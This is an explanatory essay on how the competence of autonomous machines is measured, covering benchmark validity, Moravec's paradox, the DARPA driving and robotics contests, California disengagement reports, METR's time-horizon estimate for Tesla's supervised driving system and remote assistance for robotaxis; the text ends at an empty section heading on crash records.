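# Benchmarks and milestones for physical and general competence in autonomous machines

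## What benchmarks and milestones are meant to measure

People judge how capable autonomous machines are, from driverless cars to game-playing programs and laundry-folding robots, mainly by benchmarks and milestones. A benchmark is a repeatable test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, such as counting how many of fifty standard objects a robot arm can pick up. It lets researchers compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's. A milestone is a single achievement, often named in advance, that people take as a sign of progress, such as the first win by a computer over a world chess champion.

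Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a benchmark, change one thing in it and measure how often a machine fails. A milestone usually happens once, at a time and place the organisers chose, and a single success gives no failure rate. Milestones are easier to understand, however, because a win over a champion needs no explanation, while readers need to know the scoring rules to interpret a score of 71. It is difficult to infer an ability from either kind of result. For example, a robot that has put fifty objects in a box may not be able to tidy a room.

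### Skill, autonomy and generality

Headlines about robots tend to conflate skill, autonomy and generality. Skill is how well a machine does one task. Autonomy means that no human controls or helps the machine during the task. Generality is the range of tasks and conditions in which the machine performs well, including ones it was not built or trained for.

Suppose a household owns three machines that differ in skill, autonomy and generality. The chess computer has only skill. It beats everyone in the family, but it does nothing except play chess, and someone has to type in each move and shift the pieces. The robot vacuum has autonomy but little else, since it runs every night unsupervised and leaves half the dirt behind. The third machine, a robot with two arms, has some generality. It can attempt any chore, from cracking eggs to folding shirts, but only at the level of a clumsy beginner,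 and a person with a remote control has to rescue it at every second step.

Whether the clumsy robot counts as general depends on where one sets the bar. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems into levels, treats performance as depth (how a system compares with people at a given task) and generality as breadth (the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance). The robot is general by the standard of an unskilled person, but it doesn't match the median skilled adult at any task. The scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality, but they do not require it for artificial general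 intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks, so a system could reach the top of their scale without being able to pick up a cup.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard measure of autonomy and adapted one from cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5. At level 4 the vehicle does all the driving under specific conditions, and at level 5 it does so under all conditions. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for, such as roads, weather, speeds or surroundings, its operating domain. The step from level 4 to level 5 adds generality rather than autonomy, since a level 4 car already needs no driver within its domain. This is a large part of what one needs to know about driverless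 taxis, because their operators choose the streets.

### Validity, and four questions to ask of a result

Validity is the extent to which a result is evidence for the ability people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from answers to a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks also measure abilities indirectly. Unlike length, "mathematical ability" has no definite metric, and a software engineer and a cognitive scientist may want quite different things from a test of it.

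A benchmark's label does not establish what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks to see whether those that share a label also rank AI models in a similar order. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a question set for measuring social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests, so a good BBQ score may mostly be a sign of good reasoning.

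Psychologists distinguish many kinds of validity. For tests of machines that act in the world, four questions cover most of what matters: whether the test samples the ability it claims to measure, whether the comparison with humans is fair, whether the results account for any help people gave, and whether the score holds when conditions change.

The first concern is sampling, because tests that are easy to score are rarely representative. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the issue as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure. The usual example is the bar exam. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and that exams reward exactly what language models do well.

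*RoboChallenge* (2025) makes a more modest claim for its benchmark on physical robots, describing it as a necessary condition for general robotics. The tasks come from homes, restaurants and workplaces, and are simple enough for a person to do without training. A robot that fails them therefore lacks general competence, but passing doesn't prove that a robot has it. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for AGI, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They say failure may rule a system out, but it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough.

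Designers can also check whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test by removing the information that ability depends on. *RUIBench* (2026), a set of 30 robot tasks, includes some in which the robot must discover a hidden fact, such as which pot covers an egg, or respond to movement. A scripted program with full information solved all 70 control missions. When it had to plan from the first camera frame alone, it solved 4 of the 35 missions that require discovery or a response to movement, each time by guessing. Those tasks therefore cannot be passed from a single frame except by luck. Few benchmarks include this kind of check, although it takes little effort.

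A claim that a machine is "human-level" needs to specify which humans it is compared with. A machine that plays the violin better than half of all adults can still play very badly, because most adults cannot play at all. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill; for writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The test conditions matter as much as the comparison group. A chess program that receives the position of every piece as data does not have to see the board, as its human opponent does, and a robot with unlimited time is not doing the same job as a worker on a shift. The human baseline, which is the human score used for comparison, therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the machine's score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, finds that existing benchmarks of general ability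 lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Reports can easily leave out help from people. This help may be an intervention, meaning any human act that helps or overrides the machine during its task, on the spot or from a distance, or teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine directly throughout. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that robot vehicles of the 1990s had driven themselves across entire countries "mostly unaided", a phrase that leaves unclear how much people helped. He also describes factory robots that ran alone, but only after expert programmers had tuned the software for each segment of each route. This kind of help does not reduce autonomy as defined above, since it ends before the task begins, but it does reduce generality, because a programmer must tune the software again for every new route. Morris and colleagues place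 Amazon Mechanical Turk, a web service that gives small jobs to human workers, at the far end of the range of human help. They class it as general but not as AI, since people supply the ability.

Benchmarks are also meant to measure whether a machine still performs well when conditions change. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) described game-playing systems that outperformed people but failed badly after a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels of the image. A good test makes such changes deliberately and keeps everything else the same. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) compared performance on eight robot tasks, including stacking, insertion and cloth folding, with and without a mirror in the scene, using the same instructions and criteria for success. Tests also need to cover enough time. Moravec reports that customers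 rejected factory robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into corners or fell down stairs. The customers wanted six months between mistakes, which an afternoon's demonstration could not establish.

### Why a test wears out

A test samples an ability, and its score is good evidence of that ability as long as whatever raises the score also raises the ability. This stops being true once developers choose designs by their score, because they keep every change that raises it, including changes that fit only the test. A team that tries two hundred versions of a robot controller on the same ten objects under the same lamp, and keeps the best one, has partly selected for those objects and that lamp, even if nobody cheated. With software, test questions can also end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, and the system may then recall an answer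 that it should have had to work out.

Moravec's factory robots are a clear example of how an honestly earned record of reliability on one route can be almost no evidence of reliability on others. Engineers fixed the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent, and so on until some robots worked for years without a fault. But they were this reliable only on prearranged routes, and a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor still disrupted them.

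One defence is to withhold part of the test. *RUIBench* gives developers 15 versions of each task and scores systems on 20 others, with different object locations and hidden facts. This protects against memorising particular layouts, but not against building a machine that can do only the benchmark's 30 tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each test item, which would let outsiders see what makes up a score. Doing so could somewhat weaken the first defence, because developers can train on any item that becomes public.

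Milestones stop being useful measures sooner than benchmarks do. A benchmark's designers can write new items, but a milestone is one fixed target, often with a prize or a reputation attached, and the easiest way to reach it may be to build a machine that does only that one thing.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the best-known reason to think that tests of reasoning cannot replace tests of movement, even though they are far easier to build and score. The paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, proved harder for computers than chess or logic, which people find hard. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

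Moravec's later essay *The Universal Robot* describes how the contrast became apparent. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs already did about as well as college freshmen. The best of the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec also notes that Carnegie Mellon University had built two chess computers that could play at grandmaster strength if someone typed in their opponents' moves, while robotics at the time could produce only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

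His explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. People overlook these skills because everyone has them, and so do most animals. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it poorly, but until computers arrived, nothing did it better.

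Moravec estimated from the circuits of the retina that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match one human retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. (By 2000 his figure for the brain was a hundred trillion, and he called the extrapolation risky.) He also estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, roughly level in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. He attributed the paradox to a shortage of computing power, which he expected two or three more decades of faster chips to make up.

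The main doubt is that the pattern may reflect which tasks researchers chose to study. Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI, called the idea a myth five years before *Mind Children*. In his account, the field split between about 1955 and 1965. One group worked on recognising patterns, while the other worked on games, theorems and puzzles and thought pattern recognition was intellectually trivial. He said this split led to the belief that higher reasoning is easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals are hard.

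The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the argument a more exact form in 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, get solved with little notice. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, attract little serious work. The other two groups include tasks such as football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search, which is the reverse. Anyone who looks only at those two groups will find that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, whether or not that holds for tasks in general. Narayanan adds that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that people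 stopped citing computer vision, once a standard example, after deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012.

This seems right as an objection to a general law. It is weaker against the chess example, where people worked on both halves of the problem and succeeded at one long before the other. But that is only one pair of tasks, and it became famous because the contrast is so striking. The paradox is a good reason not to infer physical competence from a score in a game of pure thought, but there is little support for using it to predict what will be hard for machines next.

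### How a machine comes by its behaviour

A policy is the rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. Engineers once wrote these rules by hand, but in many newer robots the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands many times a second.

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a policy by trial and error. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec imagines a kitchen robot that bangs its elbow whenever it chops beef with a particular hand. Each bang makes the robot less likely to choose that hand, so it gradually switches to the other.

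Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks things, so developers often train a policy in a simulator and then run it on the real machine, which they call simulation-to-real transfer. Moravec's robot would rehearse its beef Stroganoff many times in simulation, treating every simulated knock as real. The transfer fails where the simulator doesn't match the world, such as in how much force it takes to turn a tap, so a success rate in simulation is weak evidence about the physical robot until that robot has done the task.

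## The DARPA driving and robotics contests, 2004 to 2015

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held four contests between 2004 and 2015 in which teams ran physical machines on a course in public. Two were desert races, one was a drive through traffic on a former air base, and the last sent robots through a mock disaster site. All four were staged demonstrations, so they were milestones rather than benchmarks, but because DARPA ran the desert race twice, one year's machines can be roughly compared with the next.

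### The desert races

Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Progress was slow, and DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours. Nobody could drive the course beforehand, and the rules banned remote control. A crewed vehicle followed each robot for emergency stops (Route Fifty, *Robot racers*, 2004).

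The race took place on 13 March 2004, and no vehicle came close to finishing. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists 106 applicants and 15 qualifiers, two of which withdrew before the start. Four more never left the start area, including one that circled the wrong way and one whose brakes locked. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it veered off a mountain switchback and caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle stopped on a hill with its engine running because it did not apply enough throttle to climb.

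DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005, on a 132-mile course that started and finished at Primm. Of the 195 teams that applied, 23 started and five finished. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under six hours and 54 minutes, at an average of 19.1 mph. Four finished within ten hours. The fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, spent the night idling in the desert after officials stopped it at sunset. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the only help TerraMax received was five gallons of diesel and the commands to stop and restart.

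The winning robot, Stanley, drove without human control, but its task was narrower than "driving across a desert" suggests. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 map points, with the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limit along the way. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the winning team's own account, explains that the file made large-scale route planning unnecessary, so the race mainly tested whether a robot could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. Officials also paused slower robots so that faster ones could pass them while they were stationary.

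The increase from 7 miles to 132 also overstates the progress somewhat. The 2004 course reached a difficult mountain section within seven miles, whereas the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and ended with its hardest stretch, a steep, narrow descent called Beer Bottle Pass. Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert* (2004) called it debatable whether DARPA should have run the first race in the opposite direction, because the Primm end had silt beds and a steep ridge of its own. Still, the layout alone cannot explain why five vehicles finished in 2005 when none had in 2004.

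### What changed between 2004 and 2005

The main change was in software. DARPA had told teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the course. Tom Strat, the deputy manager of the 2004 race, said afterwards that some vehicles had followed their GPS points accurately but could not sense obstacles, while others sensed obstacles well but reacted to ones that weren't there. Stanley's designers put much of their effort into eliminating these phantom obstacles.

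Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, each tilted to scan a line across the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. As the car moved, the scans built up a three-dimensional map, which the software divided into a grid. In the simplest version, a cell counted as blocked if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres. Cells with readings but no such pair counted as drivable, and cells without readings counted as unknown. But the car pitched and rolled, and an error of half a degree in its estimated tilt shifts a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, enough to make flat ground look like an obstacle. Under this rule the software misclassified 12.6% of the ground known to be drivable.

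The team noticed that the false heights came mainly from comparing points measured at different moments, because the tilt error drifts over time. They therefore treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time between the two measurements. The software marked an obstacle only if

P(|Z₁ − Z₂| > δ) > α,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two heights, δ is the height threshold and α is the probability required. To tune these settings, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, and then searched for the settings that best reproduced those labels. On separate test data, the error rate on drivable ground fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle hardly changed.

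The lasers detected terrain far enough ahead for Stanley to drive at about 25 mph, but the team estimated that it would need to reach 35 mph to complete the course. A colour camera provided the extra range. The software found ground that the lasers had classed as drivable in the camera image and used those pixels as examples. It then classified more distant pixels by how closely their colours matched. Because new examples arrived continuously, the classifier could adapt within a second when the car moved from pavement to grass. The team used the camera only to control speed, since colours also change on flat ground. If the camera showed no clear corridor within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later without the camera, possibly behind Sandstorm.

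Stanley also slowed down on rough ground, because the jolt from a bump increases roughly in proportion to speed. The software measured vertical shocks, cut the car's speed when they exceeded a limit, and then raised it gradually. The team chose the limit and the rate of recovery by matching how a person drove a rugged part of the 2004 course. The rule couldn't protect the car from the first rut, but it helped where ruts came in groups.

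Extensive testing mattered as much as any of these methods. In December 2004 a person had to take over from Stanley about once a mile. By July 2005 it was once every 20 miles, and no one had to take over in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event. All of this testing took place in a narrow range of driving conditions, and some of the software depended on those conditions. One of the most useful routines kept the car in the middle of the road, because rocks and fence posts on desert roads are mostly at the sides. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

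### The Urban Challenge

DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Of 89 teams that applied, 35 went to a qualifying event and 11 reached the final. The finalists received a road map two days ahead but got the list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start, so each vehicle had to plan its own route. The vehicles also had to merge, park, take turns at four-way stops and get around blocked roads, in traffic with other robots and professionally driven cars. The result depended on driving quality as well as speed. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged the driving against the California driver's handbook.

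Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, won the $2 million first prize. The team's account, *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), gives the course length as 52 miles and Boss's lead over Stanford's Junior, which came second, as about 19 minutes.

DARPA counts six robots as finishers, but Urmson and colleagues add that three of them, from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human intervention. The winner, Boss, used its error-recovery system 17 times. The system tried increasingly risky manoeuvres until the car could move on, and its first attempt solved 14 of the 17 problems, usually in ways a spectator would not have noticed. Boss also made two needless U-turns because its software wrongly detected traffic blocking an empty lane.

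The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. The winning team wrote that neither systems engineering nor automated software checking could yet establish that such a vehicle would behave as intended.

### The Robotics Challenge finals

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, DARPA turned to robots that could work in places built for people but too dangerous for them. The Robotics Challenge finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each of the 23 teams had an hour to take its robot through eight tasks: drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, get past rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task that changed each day. Teams knew the other seven tasks in advance and could practise on copies of them. Each task was worth one point, the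 faster team won ties, and each team kept the better of its two runs.

Three teams scored all eight points. The South Korean university KAIST won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with its robot DRC-HUBO, ahead of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Carnegie Mellon. DARPA awarded the three teams a total of $3.5 million.

These robots had much less autonomy than Stanley or Boss. Their operators sat out of sight of the course and relied on data the robots sent back. DARPA deliberately degraded the connection. While a robot was working indoors, the fast link that carried images cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time, leaving only a very slow one. This favoured robots that could complete a whole step of a task on one command over those whose operators steered every movement by hand. Typically a person decided what to do next, identified the valve or door handle in the sensor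 data and approved the planned movement, while the software worked out the footsteps and joint angles and kept the robot balanced. The division of work varied between teams and the score did not record it, so a score of eight points reflects the combined performance of a robot and its operators and does not show how far the robot would have got alone.

Many robots fell, including while getting out of the vehicle and crossing the rubble. They had no safety ropes, and a team that went onto the course to rescue its robot lost at least ten minutes. KAIST avoided much of the problem by fitting wheels to DRC-HUBO's legs so it could kneel and roll across flat ground. Carnegie Mellon's robot, which could roll on tracks, fell and got up without help. The contest let robots roll instead of walking where they could, unlike the humanoid races of later years, so a good score is only weak evidence of good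 walking.

### What a single success is evidence of

DARPA claimed in its 2006 report that the desert race had shown conclusively that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. The claim is fair, since a single finish is enough to prove that this was possible, but a single finish does not show that vehicles could do it reliably.

If a car fails at random, on average once every M miles, its chance of completing 132 miles without a failure is e^(−132/M). For a car that fails every 20 miles, as Stanley did in July 2005, the chance is about 1 in 700. For one that fails every 1,000 miles it is 88%, and for one that fails every 100,000 miles it is 99.9%. Finishing the race is therefore strong evidence that a car fails less often than every 20 miles, but it barely distinguishes a car that fails every 1,000 miles from one that fails every 100,000, a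 difference that matters greatly to anyone who wants to remove the driver. At the 95% confidence level, one clean run of 132 miles is compatible with a failure every 44 miles. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 miles, a car would need to drive about 30,000 miles without one, the equivalent of about 227 desert races in a row.

People remember the winner, which also creates a selection effect. If all 23 starters in 2005 had failed once every 100 miles on average, about six would still have finished. More than half had stopped by mile 26, so they were clearly not equally good, but winning in a large field depends partly on luck.

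Even 227 races on the same course would not settle the question. Many rare failures come from unusual situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, and a prepared course leaves most of these out. The calculation assumes that future driving conditions will be like those already encountered, which a staged event cannot establish.

Stanley finished its race despite faults that the official result does not show. Its laser data stalled 17 times, almost always between miles 22 and 35, and four of those stalls made the car swerve significantly around obstacles that did not exist. Once it drove briefly up a bank, which happened to be drivable. On Beer Bottle Pass, however, Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 centimetres further to the left would have been fatal in many places. If the same fault had occurred there, Stanley might have lost the race, and the official result would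 have made it look like a much worse machine.

Some predictions made after the 2007 Urban Challenge were too optimistic because they treated a demonstration as a forecast. In January 2008 General Motors, one of Boss's sponsors, said it expected to have driverless cars on the road around 2018. Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous, but when and where people could get one. Campbell, How and Murray were more cautious in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, pointing to long-term research problems that the contest had not solved. Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, almost 13 years after the Urban Challenge, and only in part of the Phoenix area. General Motors was only about two years out on the date, but it had been talking about cars that people could buy and take wherever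 they liked. The contest had shown that the basic technology could work, but not how long it would take to find and fix the remaining failures, which turned out to be most of the work.

DARPA has answered such criticism by saying that it wanted to start a field rather than certify a product. DARPA (2014) distinguishes the immediate goal of crossing the desert from the longer-term aim of speeding up the technology's development. Its 2004 report had already declared the first race a success because it attracted new people and ideas, citing more than 450 television news segments and 45 million website hits. This was partly a change of emphasis. The race manager had spent months predicting a winner, and it was only at a press conference before the start that Strat redefined victory as winning over young engineers. Publicity is also poor evidence of technical progress. The participants' later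 work is better evidence. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanley's team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of the Boss team later led the project, which became Waymo.

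## Counting how often a human must step in

Stanley's team judged its progress before the desert race by how far the car drove before a person had to take over. Developers of cars for public roads have used the same measure, miles per intervention, which is the distance a car drives itself divided by the number of times a human takes over. The number rises as the car needs less help, but it also depends on where people drive the car and how readily they take over.

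### What the SAE levels classify

A car's level of automation determines whether anyone should be ready to step in. The six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divide the work of driving between a person and a machine. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the person is still the driver and must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating domain, and the person must take over when the system requests it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways as an example of level 3. At levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over.

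SAE International assigns a level by the role that the design gives the person, regardless of how well the system drives or what the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control is therefore still the driver. A system whose maker requires supervision would stay at level 2 even after a year without a mistake, and driving badly would not lower a level 4 taxi's level. The level belongs to the feature in use rather than to the vehicle, so one car can operate at level 2 on one trip and level 4 on the next.

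### California's disengagement reports

The best-known figures on interventions come from California, where from 2014 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined this as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, the cause, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also had to report how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month.

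This definition requires the company to judge whether safety really required the driver to act, because a test driver who brakes for a wobbling cyclist never finds out whether the car would have braked anyway. One company could count every such case, while another could replay them in a simulator and count only those that would have ended in a collision. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will also report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though its testing is safer.

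The choice of roads matters just as much. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so outsiders could not calculate separate rates for city streets and highways.

Suppose a self-driving car needs help once every 50 miles in the city and once every 200 miles on the highway. In its first year it drives 9,000 miles, all in the city, and needs help 180 times. The next year the company keeps the same software but moves two-thirds of the driving to the highway. The 3,000 city miles now produce 60 interventions and the 6,000 highway miles produce 30, for a total of 90. The company can report 100 miles per intervention, up from 50, although the car drives the same way it did before.

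Measuring time instead of distance removes part of the problem. If the car averages 30 mph in the city and 60 mph on the highway, the mean time between interventions rises from 100 minutes to 133, an increase of a third. The company would have to report each type of road separately, or weight the types the same way every year, to remove the rest. Even then, "city" could mean a quiet suburb or the centre of San Francisco.

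In California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, officials said these reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out systems below level 3 and any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. A company's most mature cars were therefore no longer counted once they entered commercial service.

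California abolished the disengagement report in rules adopted on 28 April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report total miles, hard braking, system failures and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The car's data can show whether this happened, without anyone having to judge what safety required.

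The new reports close the largest gap in the old ones by also covering commercial service, except for hard braking. But companies only have to report takeovers that follow a malfunction, so they may not report those where working software made a poor choice. They can also still improve their figures by driving on quieter roads.

### How fast Tesla's supervised system improved

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to compare progress in driving with progress in software and reasoning. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human professional. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR normally estimates this from results on many tasks of different lengths, by fitting a curve which in its simplest form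 is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's average β on its software tasks is about 0.6, which means that the odds of failure grow by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) used a different method for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, the version studied is a level 2 system, which needs constant driver supervision. METR took its data from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines driver surveys with records from two independent apps. It left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance into time at 30 mph for the city and 60 mph for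 the highway. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

If disengagements happen at a constant average rate of once every M minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/M), the same formula as for the desert race. Setting this equal to one half gives a horizon of M × ln 2, or about 0.69M. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

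METR found that FSD's horizon had grown by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling roughly every 20 months. Horizons on tests of software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months. Over three years, 0.6 doublings a year multiplies a horizon by about 3.5, while a doubling every four months multiplies it by 512. Converting a mean to a horizon does not affect this comparison, because multiplying every value by 0.69 leaves the growth rate unchanged. The comparison does depend on whether the drivers' records are a fair sample.

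METR notes that people may turn on Tesla's FSD only where they expect it to work well. The data would understate FSD's progress if drivers tried it on harder roads as it improved, and overstate it if they came to trust it more and took over less readily. METR also thinks Waymo, the robotaxi company, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the figures this method needs. The 20-month estimate therefore covers only one company's product up to mid-2025, and self-driving cars in general may have improved at a different rate.

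The comparison with software is also flawed because METR used records from everyday use only for driving, and benchmarks for every other field. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, partly because developers can run and score them cheaply and train their systems on similar tasks. Some of the gap between 20 months and a few months may therefore come from the difference between real conditions and tests, rather than anything special about driving.

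Tesla has also run what it describes as a fully autonomous robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. METR's method cannot measure a service like this once nobody in the car is supervising, because no driver is there to disengage the system and any human help has to come from outside the car.

### Remote assistance

People can help a robotaxi over a mobile connection in two ways. Under California's new rules, a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant only gives the car information or advice, such as a suggested path around an obstacle, and the car's software works out how to move.

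In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that it has no remote drivers and that its assistants do not watch cars continuously. They answer requests from the software, which can reject their advice. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it says it had never used the tool outside training.

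Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that has nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla disclosed this in one of seven company letters that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published after Edward Markey, a US senator, asked how these services use remote staff.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff help their vehicles, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figures a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is not material, because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. Some requests are only for an assistant to check whether the car is clean. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead.

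These objections to a single total are reasonable and resemble the problems with disengagement reports, but they are also a reason to publish more detail. Markey had asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would separate a cleanliness check from help with driving, and the companies did not provide that either. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are shares of an unknown total, so they do not show whether its cars need help less often.

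In February 2026, Waymo had too few assistants on duty to be driving all of its moving cars. It had about 70 at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, so even if the cars averaged 60 mph, about 400 would be moving at any moment.

However, the same figures are also consistent with frequent advice. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer three or four requests per ride. The true number could be far lower, but the staffing figures are not enough to determine it.

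Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat can still differ in how autonomous they are. A car that needs advice once a mile and one that needs it once every thousand miles can both be level 4, because the software does the driving in both. If autonomy means working without human help as well as without human control, the second car is much more autonomous. How often a car needs advice matters in practice because bad advice can lead to bad driving. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all said that their software would reject dangerous advice.

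Averages can also hide days when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly reports that emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. A small pool of assistants can support thousands of cars only if few of the cars need help at the same time.

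Many stops of this kind may still go uncounted under California's new rules. A stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives advice and then drives away by itself, the company does not have to report the stop as an immobilisation.

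## The crash record of driverless taxis

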